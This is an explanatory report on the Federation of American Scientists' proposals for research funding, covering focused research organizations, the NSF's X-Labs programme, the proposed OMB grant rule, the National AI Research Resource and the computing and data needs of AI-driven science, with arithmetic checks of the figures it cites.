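# The Federation of American Scientists' proposals on AI for science and new research institutions

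## Who are the Federation of American Scientists and Dan Correa, and what do they want to change in research funding?

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is a nonprofit science policy organisation in Washington, D.C., founded in 1945. It has long advocated openness about nuclear weapons. Under its chief executive, Daniel Correa, FAS has expanded its work to all of science policy, including how the US government funds research. FAS staff, and outside experts whom FAS helps to write proposals, have published detailed plans on that subject. Some of the plans would create new kinds of research institution, such as focused research organizations (FROs), which are time-limited teams that build one tool or dataset for a whole field. Others would provide shared computing and data for AI-driven science, or federal money for research on the inner workings and safety of AI models.

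Correa trained in law and economics at Yale and has spent his career in innovation policy. He was the first employee of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, according to *Daniel Correa*, his staff biography at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). He then worked for four years in the Obama White House as assistant director for innovation policy at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). His later project at Stanford recruited technical experts to write policy proposals. He went on to found the Day One Project, which does similar work on a larger scale, helping scientists turn ideas into memos for government. He ran Day One, now an FAS programme, before becoming the head of FAS. His publications include a 2022 memo on how the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, could test awarding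 some grants by lottery.

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) announced on 30 October that Kumar Garg will become interim chair of its board in January 2027. He will replace Gilman Louie, a technology investor who has been chair since 2009. Garg is president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which directs donors' money to science and technology. Such donors have an interest in several FAS proposals, because the federal government could take over or expand the funding of work they have started.

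### How an idea becomes a memo, and whose view it is

FAS calls its method "policy entrepreneurship" and usually practises it through policy sprints. The Federation of American Scientists' *Progress Studies Policy Accelerator* (2022) describes one that FAS ran with the Institute for Progress, then a newly launched think tank. Over seven weeks, 18 contributors drafted and revised proposals, took comments from veteran policymakers and published the results. Their subjects ranged from research on ageing to school systems. The title of one memo, *Fund Organizations, Not Projects*, summarizes a theme of much of FAS's later work. For a 2026 sprint on Colorado state policy, FAS and two partners picked nine ideas from dozens of applications, and the authors wrote memos that included step-by-step instructions for carrying out the ideas.

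After publishing a memo, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) still has to get it to someone with a budget. One way is to respond to formal consultations. In February 2025 OSTP asked the public what a national plan for AI should contain, and FAS replied with *Securing American AI Leadership*, a long list of recommendations developed with outside experts, including contributors to two earlier sprints. Another way is to keep arguing for an idea. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques, both former FAS fellows, made the case for FROs in a 2020 memo. When Correa interviewed them in December 2025, the NSF was planning to fund independent labs in the same style.

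The byline is the best guide to whose view a document expresses. A Day One memo by an outside contributor gives that contributor's view. FAS chose the idea and helped to develop it, so it clearly thought the idea worth hearing, but that does not mean it endorses every recommendation. A comment that FAS submits to an agency in its own name, with phrases such as "FAS believes", states the organisation's position, and Correa's signed articles state his. When FAS includes a contributor's idea in its own submission to government, as it did with many in 2025, that idea becomes part of FAS's position.

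The 2025 consultation led to *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. OSTP led the drafting and oversees the work that follows. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a congressional hearing, describes the plan's three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Under the innovation pillar, the plan recommends that agencies prioritise research on AI interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings), widen access to scientific datasets, and lay the foundations for a lasting National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data. Congress still has to fund these recommendations. Several match what FAS had asked for, but this is weak evidence of FAS's influence, since the White House received more than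 10,000 comments and a bipartisan House task force had already called for wider access to computing power.

### The project grant and the work it leaves out

Most federal support for university science comes as project grants. An agency such as the NSF publishes a call for proposals. A researcher writes a proposal for a specific piece of work, and the university submits it. Other scientists in the field score it against stated criteria, a process called peer review (the NSF calls it merit review). A programme officer at the agency then weighs the scores and recommends whether to fund the work. The money goes to the university, which employs the staff and accounts for the spending.

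Correa (2026), in *FAS Comment on Proposed Rule Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance*, reports that the NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and makes roughly 8,300 awards, so about one proposal in five succeeds. The agency estimates that a proposal takes 120 hours to prepare, which comes to some 5.2 million hours a year, or more than 600 hours for each award. The mean award is $211,000 a year and lasts 3.1 years; the median is $154,000 a year. Budgets for the 2023 research awards covered 28,673 graduate students and 4,398 postdoctoral researchers. That is about three students and half a postdoc per award, so the typical grant pays for part of one professor's laboratory.

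Suppose a branch of biology needs measurements of how 100,000 proteins bind to a standard set of molecules, all taken in the same way so that anyone can train a prediction model on them. The work would take 25 people, most of them engineers, software developers and technicians, five years. At an assumed cost of $200,000 per person per year, the payroll is $5 million a year. An average NSF award would cover one of the 25 people. The team's leader would need two dozen such awards at the same time, each with a one-in-five chance of success, and most would run out before the dataset was complete. Graduate students could not easily fill the posts, because they need papers of their own to earn a degree and would produce few if they spent years keeping a measuring robot calibrated.

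A company could hire the 25 people, but it would need something to sell. If it published the data, competitors could copy it for free and nobody would have a reason to pay. If it sold access to a few drug firms, it might make enough money to survive, but most of the field would not have the data. The finished dataset, once published, is what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and the supplier cannot exclude people who do not pay. Behind a paywall, it would meet only the first condition. Private firms tend to supply too little of public goods because most of the benefit goes to people who never become customers. This is the standard argument for public funding, but the most common form of public funding here comes in amounts too small and for periods too short to do this work.

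This gap has exceptions. The government helped to organise the Human Genome Project, which FAS holds up as a model, and the Department of Energy runs national laboratories with large permanent staffs. More recently, according to the House Science Committee, the NSF committed $75 million to a project led by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI to build open AI models for science, and the chipmaker NVIDIA committed another $77 million. So agencies can fund big teams outside universities when they choose to. But a group with a good plan for a shared dataset still has no regular call for proposals to answer, and the case for FROs and similar institutions rests largely on this lack.

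### What FAS told the White House about grants in 2026

FAS gave its fullest recent account of the grant system in response to new rules for nearly all federal grants, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed on 29 May 2026. The stated purpose of OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) was to prevent waste and misuse of tax money and to hold recipients to account. More than 40 agencies joined the proposal. Senior political appointees would review each discretionary award before it was issued, and awards would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", according to the law firm Debevoise's summary, *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026). Agencies would also gain wider powers to cancel grants, and work with foreign partners would face new limits.

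Correa sent FAS's comment on 13 July. FAS agreed that the system needs repair, writing that merit review has "calcified" and become "slow and risk-averse", though the comment offers no data for that judgement. But FAS urged the budget office to reconsider the whole proposal, or at least to complete its analysis of the rule's effects and publish a plan for phasing in the changes. It also asked the office not to adopt three provisions: review by political appointees, the wider power to cancel grants, and a ban on international collaboration. Instead of the ban, FAS preferred rules on disclosing foreign ties.

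FAS objected that review by appointees would make a slow process slower and less predictable. Peer review leaves a record that an applicant can read and challenge. Under the proposal, an appointee could not defer to the peer reviewers, but would face no deadline, settled criteria or appeal. A university cannot sensibly hire staff for a project that an official might block at the last moment for unforeseeable reasons. FAS also drafted fallback wording in case the budget office kept the appointee review. Under the fallback, an appointee would have 30 days to decide, after which the award would normally go ahead. The agency would have to publish its criteria before the application deadline, and a rejected applicant would get a written explanation tied to one of those criteria.

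The fallback wording helps explain how FAS can criticise merit review and still defend it here. It makes peer reviewers' advice explicitly non-binding, so an official could overrule them if the decision was on time, in writing and on published grounds. Supporters of the rule can fairly say that voters elect a president, not peer reviewers, to set priorities for public money. FAS's draft leaves room for that, since an agency could publish a priority as a criterion. But an agency could not justify a refusal by citing the president's priorities only in general terms.

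The proposed rule would also make grants easier to cancel. At present an agency can end a grant if the recipient breaks the terms or makes too little progress, if Congress cuts the funding, or if the award no longer serves the programme's goals and its original terms allowed cancellation for that reason. The rule would let an agency end a grant whenever it no longer fitted the agency's priorities or the national interest at the time. This power, called termination for convenience, comes from government purchasing contracts. The agency would have to give the recipient only a brief summary of its reasons, and the recipient could not appeal a cancellation based on priorities. FAS argued that researchers hire people, enrol students and commit matching funds expecting a grant to run its full term if they do the work, and that some would stop applying without that assurance. If the rule kept this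 power, FAS wanted it to require a written finding of fact, 90 days' notice and a right of appeal.

The danger is greater for the institutions FAS wants than for an ordinary laboratory. A professor who loses one grant usually keeps a university post and may have other grants. The 25-person team in the example above has one product and one main source of income, so a cancellation in its third year would leave the dataset unfinished and the team without an employer. This point follows from the reasoning in FAS's comment, although FAS did not make it there.

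FAS's cost estimates are weaker than its argument about process. FAS put the "sunk costs" of a cancelled NSF award at about $143,000 to $196,000, assuming that 30 percent of the award remained. But its calculation (the annual award, times 3.1 years, times 30 percent) gives the money the recipient would not receive. The sunk cost is the 70 percent already spent, or about $334,000 to $458,000 on the same figures, though an unfinished project may still have some value. FAS also estimated that a ban on charging publication fees to grants would shift $125 million to $185 million a year onto NSF-funded researchers. It based this estimate on the number of papers per award at the National Institutes of Health, whose standard grants are generally larger, so the true figure is probably lower. The estimate mattered because rules with an effect above $100 million require a fuller cost-benefit analysis,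 which FAS said the budget office had not done.

The comment also proposes two reforms that FAS wants for their own sake. Grant recipients would have to publish their results within a year of finishing, including results that did not support the hypothesis. Applicants could choose to publish their proposals, with confidential parts removed. According to FAS's own research, about 70 percent of proposals never win funding. Other funders and scientists seldom see those proposals now.

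The rule is not final as of early December 2026. It drew almost half a million responses, and opponents threatened to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). On 2 September, the president signed a temporary funding law that bars the budget office from finishing the rule through 11 December; the law had passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Congress must also pass new funding by 11 December, according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026). As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to renew the block on the rule.

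Parts of the proposed rule may survive even if the block continues. The American Institute of Biological Sciences, which opposes the rule, says in its appeal *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* that the NSF has removed from its draft grant guidance the provisions that rested only on the rule, but that other agencies are writing parts of the rule into their policies. The institute wants Congress to extend the block to those agencies.

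## What are focused research organizations and X-Labs, and do they work?

In their 2020 memo, Sam Rodriques and Adam Marblestone proposed that the federal government fund sixteen focused research organizations (FROs), each of which would build one thing for its field and then close or hand the work on. Philanthropists paid for the first ones instead. In 2026 the NSF opened a programme called X-Labs, which shares its name with a plan from the Institute for Progress and takes much of its design from FROs. The NSF had listed no X-Labs awards by early December, so nearly all the evidence on whether the model works comes from the philanthropic FROs.

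### The 2020 memo

In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, Rodriques and Marblestone (2020) attribute the funding gap to incentives. Universities reward individual credit, which discourages scientists from working as one team, and companies have little reason to give away a product like the protein dataset described earlier. The government had occasionally set up similar organizations, such as five quantum research centres with $25 million a year each, but according to their memo each one needed approval from Congress.

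An FRO would have to be transformative, making later research much cheaper, faster or more reliable, usually by building a new technology. It would also have to be focused, with numerical targets or a concrete design goal. A project to build a machine that measures a cell's proteins at a hundredth of today's cost could meet both criteria, but a project to understand how cells age would be too open-ended to meet the second. If the team made an interesting discovery outside its mission, it would share the finding and leave others to pursue it.

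Each FRO would be independent of universities and national laboratories and would usually rent its own premises. A chief executive or chief technology officer would run it with a full-time core staff, and professors could advise. Rodriques and Marblestone suggested that a government programme manager, rather than a committee of peer reviewers, help conceive and select the projects, as happens at DARPA, the defence research agency. They reasoned that a single manager can back an idea on which experts disagree.

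The funding would last five to seven years. The fixed end was meant to keep an FRO from drifting from its mission or growing cautious with age, and renewal would be allowed only if an extension promised as much as the original investment. When the funding ended, a company, a larger public project or a permanent facility could take over the results.

Sixteen FROs at $25 million to $75 million each would cost $400 million to $1.2 billion. The memo's total of "roughly $1 billion" therefore assumes an average of about $62 million, well above the $50 million midpoint. The yearly figure of $5 million to $15 million per FRO matches the $25 million to $75 million range only if each FRO lasts five years. Over seven years, each would cost $35 million to $105 million. The memo describes the yearly figure as about ten times what a typical academic grant provides, but it is 24 to 71 times the NSF's mean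 award of $211,000 a year.

### What the first FROs have produced

Correa, who helped champion the proposal in 2020, recalls in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026) that federal agencies were not ready to try it until philanthropy had answered some basic questions. In 2021 Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that starts and oversees FROs. It has launched ten, with hundreds of millions of dollars from donors. Marblestone and Gamick say in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* that they looked for projects needing 10 to 30 full-time employees, $20 million to $50 million and three to seven years.

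One of the main results supporters cite is in proteomics, the large-scale measurement of proteins in biological samples. In December 2025, Marblestone told Correa in an interview accompanying FAS's *Team Science needs Teamwork* that FROs had improved the "cost-performance" of proteomics 27-fold. Correa's July 2026 essay restated this as a 27-fold reduction in cost. Marblestone and Gamick had made a narrower claim, that one FRO, the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, had developed methods to run nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel.

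These claims differ. Suppose machine time makes up 60 percent of the cost of analysing a sample, and preparation and labour make up the other 40 percent. If 27 samples share the machine time that one used to need, the total cost per sample falls to about 42 percent of what it was, a 2.4-fold saving. A 27-fold saving would require every other cost to shrink as well. Neither Marblestone nor Correa names the older method used for comparison or says who made the measurement.

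Convergent's FROs have also released what Marblestone calls the largest map of drug-target interactions, which records which drugs act on which proteins. The map is similar to the imagined protein dataset and shows that an FRO can finish and publish such a resource. Its size does not show how accurate it is or how many researchers use it. Another FRO produced a global atlas of how efficiently the ocean would absorb carbon dioxide if people added alkaline material to it. A third, E11 Bio, aims to make maps of brain wiring a hundred times cheaper but has not yet done so.

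Marblestone and Gamick count an FRO as a true success if it leads to a "scaled revolution" across a field, as cheap DNA sequencing did in biology. This is a harder test than releasing a product, and most FROs had not had time to pass it by late 2025, when a few had become new nonprofits and the first major commercial spinouts were still to come. Public claims about FROs come mainly from the people who run them and from Correa, an early advocate. An outside evaluation would need to count users, check the data and estimate what the same money would have achieved as grants.

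The founders are more open about what went wrong. They first copied DARPA's practice of writing specific numerical milestones into contracts years in advance, and found that nobody could forecast the right ones. Their FROs now keep a fixed long-term aim but revise near-term goals several times a year. Some founders struggled to make quick decisions, release imperfect work or manage a growing staff, so Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires from industry. Raising more money midway was especially hard. Several teams also needed more than good engineering to get their proofs of concept to users, and Convergent now has each FRO recruit a committee to help spread its product.

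Good scientists did apply to FROs, despite early fears that they wouldn't. Technology companies could still outbid FROs for some specialists. Convergent has also moved away from the memo's position on peer review. Marblestone told Correa that outside scientists had reviewed all of its FROs extensively, and that the reviews had helped. Rodriques now treats the five-year term as a guideline. He warned founders not to use secure funding as an excuse to stop publishing or talking to funders, since both expose their work to criticism.

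### From the Institute for Progress proposal to the NSF programme

Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, proposed a broader set of institutions in rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*. The government would fund at least 20 X-Labs at $10 million to $50 million a year each, for seven years. No more than 70 percent could win a second term, so at least six of the 20 would lose their funding. Watney divided the awards into four types:

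- X01 awards would support basic science institutes that choose their own questions, such as the Arc Institute in California.
- X02 awards would pay for teams that build a particular tool or dataset, much as FROs do.
- X03 awards would go to organisations that find and fund other projects, as Convergent does.
- X04 awards would give new teams $1 million to $3 million to plan an institution before they apply for full funding.

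The institute, known as IFP, also published a version for AI-driven science, with 25 labs and the same four types. An X-Lab would receive $70 million to $350 million over seven years, so it could be far larger than an FRO. An X01 institute would also lack the narrow goal that defines an FRO, so results from Convergent's teams are weak evidence of whether that type would work.

The NSF announced its own plan, called Tech Labs, in December 2025 and asked for public comment. In May 2026 it renamed the programme X-Labs and committed up to $1.5 billion over ten years. The programme is run by the NSF's Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which Congress created in 2022 to help turn research into practical technology. The White House backed X-Labs two months later in *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios 2026), a report to the president that recommended X-Labs for removing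 specific bottlenecks and separate "curiosity-driven institutes" for fundamental questions. The NSF programme covers only the work on bottlenecks. It corresponds to Watney's X02 awards, with a planning stage like that of X04.

An applicant first sends a proposal of up to eight pages. The NSF invites the best teams to present in person and selects some for Phase 0, which provides up to $1.5 million for nine months of planning. Two full phases follow, each lasting two to three years and paying $10 million to $50 million a year, according to the agency's slides for applicants (NSF, 2026). The agency decides before each phase whether a team may continue. A lab that completed both would cost between $40 million and $300 million, plus planning, so $1.5 billion could support about five of the most expensive labs or about 36 of the cheapest.

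The NSF pays when a team documents that it has reached an agreed milestone. Convergent had trouble with this kind of contract, but the NSF reduces some of the difficulty by letting teams propose their own milestones and renegotiate them. Teams may also earn credit for major progress even if they miss some milestones. The phases are harder to reconcile with Convergent's experience, because its founders try to secure most of an FRO's budget at the start, whereas an X-Lab can count on at most three years before the NSF decides its future.

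The NSF funds X-Labs through Other Transaction Authority, which lets it write agreements outside the ordinary rules for grants and government purchasing. Any qualified domestic organisation may apply for Phase 0, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. By Phase 1 the lab must control its own money, hiring, research and intellectual property, and its senior staff must work there full time. Senior staff may not be citizens of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The NSF first called its check on a lab's independence a "test", then renamed it an "assessment" and said it would not apply fixed rules.

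The first two topics were scientific instruments for sensing and imaging, and components for quantum systems. In September 2026, the NSF added a topic on AI, "Artificial Intelligence for Physical Systems", and invited proposals. It has since replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the title with "Super Intelligence". The topic covers robots, sensors and other machines that act in the physical world, with scientific discovery as one possible use. Proposals are due on 7 January 2027, according to *NSF X-Labs Initiative*, the University of Colorado Boulder's guide for its researchers, so no team can yet have won an award under this topic. The NSF planned to start Phase 0 for the quantum teams in December 2026, but as of 3 December it had listed no awards on its programme page.

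A later topic, "From Sequence to Function", is closer to the protein dataset example. Teams could propose models that predict how proteins interact with other molecules, along with new ways to collect training data. But the NSF wants X-Labs to go beyond publications and datasets and produce "commercially viable platforms ready for private investment". A team that wanted only to publish an excellent dataset might still struggle to win an X-Lab award. Rodriques had given Correa nearly the opposite advice in December 2025. He said federal money would add most where the work was far from commercial use or meant for everyone, because private investors already pay for much of the rest.

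### Azoulay's objection and Correa's replies

In 2026 Pierre Azoulay of MIT published an essay in *Science* that Correa describes as a careful case against relying on government to scale up independent labs. *The $1.5 Billion Fairy Tale* (Pacheco-Torgal, 2026) summarises what is evidently the same essay, without naming its author. The essay accepts that grants are bureaucratic, conservative and wasteful of scientists' time. But it argues that an institute free to spend a block grant as it sees fit also has a bureaucracy, and that its leaders may gain power over careers and money with little outside control. Grants let scientists move, think independently and apply to several funders, and they support the graduate training that later research depends on. Pacheco-Torgal adds that a researcher who falls out with a director can leave and take a grant along. Staff who left an X-Lab could not take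 its money with them.

Correa replies that X-Labs would supplement grants, and that each lab should close once it reaches its goals. This answers much of the worry about entrenched institutes. The NSF programme's two phases end after about six years, and payment by milestone gives a lab's director less freedom than a block grant would. Azoulay's objection applies more strongly to Watney's X01 institutes, which could hold block grants for 14 years. In the NSF programme, the officials who negotiate the milestones and decide which labs continue would hold much of the power that worries Azoulay.

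Correa also cites Azoulay's research on the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation that funds biomedical scientists for long periods and lets them choose their projects. Azoulay found that this support encouraged novel work. That finding supports trusting individual scientists, whereas an X-Lab hires a team to reach a goal agreed with the government. Correa's other precedent is closer to an X-Lab. In 2003, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen gave $100 million for a brain research institute, whose team mapped where genes are active in the mouse brain. Federal brain research later built on that map. But the project was private, so it supports the case for focused teams more than the case for government as their main funder.

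Correa's essay offers little on graduate training, but when the NSF announced Tech Labs, FAS proposed that students and postdoctoral researchers work full time at a lab while their university still received tuition money. The lab and the university could share their salaries, and their work could count towards both academic papers and the lab's milestones. Professors could take short-term posts, and labs could pay universities for equipment and space. The final programme could accommodate much of this, since a university may host an X-Lab and professors may join on leave. The unresolved difficulty is students' time, because a milestone can be due long before the work produces a paper.

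Universities also fear for their budgets. Correa puts X-Labs at about two percent of the NSF's research budget. Spread evenly over ten years, the $1.5 billion commitment is $150 million a year. That is 2.1 percent of the NSF's $7.18 billion research budget for 2026, or 1.7 percent of its total budget of $8.75 billion, using figures from Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software. Correa's figure is therefore right as an average, but labs do not spend evenly over a decade. Ten labs running at once on $30 million each would cost $300 million a year, or about four percent of the research budget, and would use up the commitment in five years.

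Correa says that the money comes from TIP's own budget and that reports of diversion from academic research are wrong. Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by Up to 30%* (2026) reports that the 2026 budget contained no money for X-Labs, and that NSF officials expanded the programme and hurried its launch while basic science programmes faced cuts, which gives reason to doubt that Correa's answer settles the matter. The other directorates lost nothing if TIP gave up other plans to pay for X-Labs, but they lost money indirectly if the NSF protected or enlarged TIP's share while cutting theirs. Correa gives no figures that would show which happened. Watney's proposal would explicitly have moved money from existing research budgets.

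Correa responds more broadly that universities already depend on a fragile mix of grants, tuition and endowment income, and that X-Labs give them a chance to try something new. He expects this to be a "golden" opportunity for some institutions. That may be true for those that host a lab, but it would not help a university that loses grants and doesn't get an X-Lab.

Correa's reply on public accountability is the least complete. He wants light public reporting on what the government funded and what came of it, and he sees milestone payments as a promising start. Yet when applicants were preparing their first proposals, the NSF had not said how many awards it would make or written the criteria for entering Phase 1, which it promised to give teams during Phase 0. The day before his essay appeared, Correa had submitted FAS's comment on the proposed grant rule, which demanded published criteria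 and written reasons as a fallback. Because X-Labs agreements fall outside the grant regulations, such protections would cover an X-Lab only if the NSF chose to write them into the programme or the contract.

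## What would AI-driven science need from the federal government?

Training an AI model for science takes computing power, suitable data and engineers who can work with both. Testing the model's predictions usually takes a laboratory. FAS asked for federal support for all four in *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (Correa 2025), its response to an OSTP consultation. The government's most detailed plan deals mainly with computing, through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR).

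### NAIRR, from plan to pilot

In 2020 Congress ordered a study of a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give more researchers the computing and data that big technology companies and rich universities already had. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (January 2023), written by 12 experts, put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. About $2.25 billion would pay for computers, datasets and software, in three rounds of $750 million two years apart to keep the equipment up to date. Running the system would cost another $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation $5 million. An independent operator would manage NAIRR from day to day, but supercomputing centres and other suppliers would own most of the machines.

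Congress has not provided that money. The NSF opened a smaller pilot in January 2024, using existing agency budgets and company donations. McKenzie (2024) reported in *AI Research Advocates Seek to Democratize US Supercomputing Infrastructure* that one of the pilot's six computing resources, the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was past its planned retirement date. The Energy Department had kept it running for a few extra months without additional funding.

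US-based researchers can apply to the pilot for supercomputer time or other resources that its partners offer. Awards don't include cash, so a successful team gets processor hours and technical help but has to fund salaries from other sources. Small "startup" allocations let a team try out an idea. Researchers at Cornell used one to test how well AI models could untie simulated ropes and found that the models did worse as the knots became more complex.

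The NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that within two years the pilot had reached every state and served over 600 research teams and some 6,000 students. One team is developing a model to help plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer. Another is training a model to identify crop pests from 134 million captioned images. The usage figures show demand, and they match the measures an NSF official described to Congress in 2024, which were the underserved researchers reached and the variety of their projects. To learn how much research NAIRR made possible, the NSF would have to compare the pilot's teams with similar ones that applied but were turned down.

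The NSF has since chosen the San Diego Supercomputer Center to lead a permanent operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will run the NAIRR portal, coordinate suppliers and train users. The NSF's announcement gives no budget, but Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) reported $35 million a year for up to five years, or up to $175 million. That yearly figure is more than the $30 million that a Senate committee proposed for the whole pilot in 2026, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). The $35 million may therefore be the total for all five years, or $7 million a year.

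### The CREATE AI Act and FAS's part in it

The CREATE AI Act would make NAIRR permanent. Committees in both chambers approved a version in 2024, but that Congress ended without passing it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced the bill in 2025 (Computing Research Association, *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced*, 2025). The full House Science Committee has approved it (House Science Committee, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act*, 2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced their own version on 29 April 2026, and AIP's bill tracker, *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026), lists no further action in the Senate.

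The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would give the NSF a year to establish NAIRR and an office to oversee it. Researchers, teachers and students at US universities, nonprofits, federal agencies and federally funded small businesses could apply. The office could charge fees but would have to keep a free tier. The bill authorises no sum of money. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the House version would rely on contributions from agencies and companies, with no new appropriations. Congress could therefore pass either bill and leave NAIRR about as small as the pilot.

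FAS has supported NAIRR but has said little about it. In September 2024 it signed a coalition letter, published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), that urged the House to pass the earlier bill. Correa's 2025 submission asked the administration to continue the pilot and work with Congress to "authorize and fully fund the NAIRR", but gave no design or budget. The House committee lists three endorsers of the current bill, and FAS is not one of them.

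The task force and academic witnesses such as Julia Stoyanovich of New York University make the detailed case for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). Stoyanovich told a House hearing that without NAIRR "we simply cannot compete against China", according to NYU Tandon's *NAIRR 'Essential' to maintain US leadership in AI, experts say*. If competing means building the most capable general models, the NAIRR pilot has far too little computing power to make a difference.

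### What a million chip-hours can do

Voltage Park, a cloud computing company, gave the pilot one million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips, according to the NSF. That is equivalent to 1,000 chips running for about 42 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, and a well-run job might achieve 40 percent of that. The total is then:

1,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 operations

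Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. A model trained with 10^26 operations would need about 70 donations of this size, though one trained with a tenth as many would need seven. The pilot also has to share the donation, which would give each of 600 teams eight chips for about nine days if divided equally.

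One $750 million round under the task force's plan would buy 375 million H100 hours at an assumed price of $2 per hour. That would be enough for about five training runs at the 10^26 ceiling if NAIRR bought nothing else.

Scientific models can be much smaller. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips for about 11 days. At the same 40 percent efficiency, that took roughly 3 × 10^21 operations, so the donation could cover more than 400 such runs. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, is near the upper end of the range. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per letter, training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or one and a half times what the donation could cover. These estimates exclude the trial runs before the final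 one.

A typical NAIRR team can therefore train a specialised model, adapt an open one or test existing models for security flaws, but it cannot build a rival to Claude. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested at a 2024 hearing that NAIRR reserve part of its computing for a few large projects each year. That would let a team attempt a project on the scale of Evo 2, but one such project would use more computing than the Voltage Park donation could provide to hundreds of small teams.

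### Data, engineers and laboratories

AlphaFold needed few chips partly because biologists had already done the expensive work of producing its training data. That data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of more than 200,000 experimental results that thousands of researchers built over 50 years. In the Federation of American Scientists' 2022 interview *AI for science*, the science policy expert Tom Kalil cited an estimate that recreating the collection would cost $15 billion. That is about $75,000 per result. By comparison, the million chip-hours would cost about $2 million at the price assumed above.

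Kalil blamed the shortage of such datasets partly on researchers asking what dataset they could create with a grant of $500,000 to $1 million, rather than which dataset would change their field. Kalil wanted agencies to pair large public datasets with a shared task and a public ranking of results, but acknowledged that rankings can push a field to chase scores at the expense of more original work.

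DeBenedictis, Andrew and Kelly (2025), in *Kickstarting Collaborative, AI-Ready Datasets in the Life Sciences with Government-funded Projects*, a memo for FAS, proposed that the government fund datasets through two awards. The first, of $1 million to $5 million, would let scientists in a field choose a dataset, agree on quality standards and test a way to collect it. The second, of $10 million to $50 million, would pay for automated facilities to collect the data. University and company scientists could request measurements at a subsidised price, and might keep the results private for a year or two while they filed patents or wrote papers.

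At the Protein Data Bank's cost per result, $50 million would pay for fewer than 700 results. The plan works only for measurements that machines can make cheaply, and the first award is partly a way to find out how much they cost. The budget would cover the dataset of 100,000 proteins described earlier if each protein cost no more than $500. Correa included the two-stage model in FAS's 2025 submission.

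Some knowledge never gets into a dataset. *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works*, Reinhardt's essay for the Institute for Progress, gives the example of making carbon nanotubes. A published recipe may include the temperature and the catalyst, but not that the reactor needs three hours to settle or that residue from the last run affects the yield. Reinhardt proposes laboratories that would do serious research while recording everything from body-camera video to keystrokes, and would train AI models on the recordings. The programme would cost $2 billion over eight years, starting with 20 pilots at $10 million each and continuing with the best five. Reinhardt cites no trial in which such recordings made a model better at laboratory work. The pilots could provide that evidence for $200 million before the government committed the rest.

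The shortage of engineers is easier to document. IFP argues that AI-driven science needs machine learning researchers, biologists, roboticists and software engineers working together full time, while the standard National Institutes of Health grant supports one lead scientist's project at about $600,000 a year. To support such teams, IFP proposes AI-focused X-Labs. Correa also supports new labs, but adds a simpler recommendation that agencies encourage applicants to budget for software engineers, automation specialists and data managers. This would help larger projects most, since an average NSF award covers only about one such salary.

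A good model can propose more candidates than a laboratory can test. Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million possible crystals, of which about 380,000 appeared stable. Self-driving labs, in which robots run experiments and software chooses the next one, could work through such a list faster than people can. The Institute for Progress says they can run hundreds of experiments a day. At 200 a day, one lab would need more than five years to try each stable candidate once, and many of them would need several attempts.

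Most existing self-driving labs are small. In another FAS memo, *Accelerating Materials Science with AI and Robotics*, Ball (2024) recommended that the Energy Department build one or two larger pilot labs for $20 million to $40 million, and spend $100 million on physics and chemistry datasets and $10 million to $100 million on models. Scientists across the country could book the labs as they now book the department's supercomputers. Ball expects these labs to suit routine, repeatable work on materials such as thin films, polymers and batteries. Correa asked for a wider network of "cloud labs" that researchers in many fields could control remotely.

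### If AI companies make the discoveries anyway

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It used far more private computing power than NAIRR can offer. A sceptic could reasonably ask why taxpayers should fund much smaller machines for university scientists.

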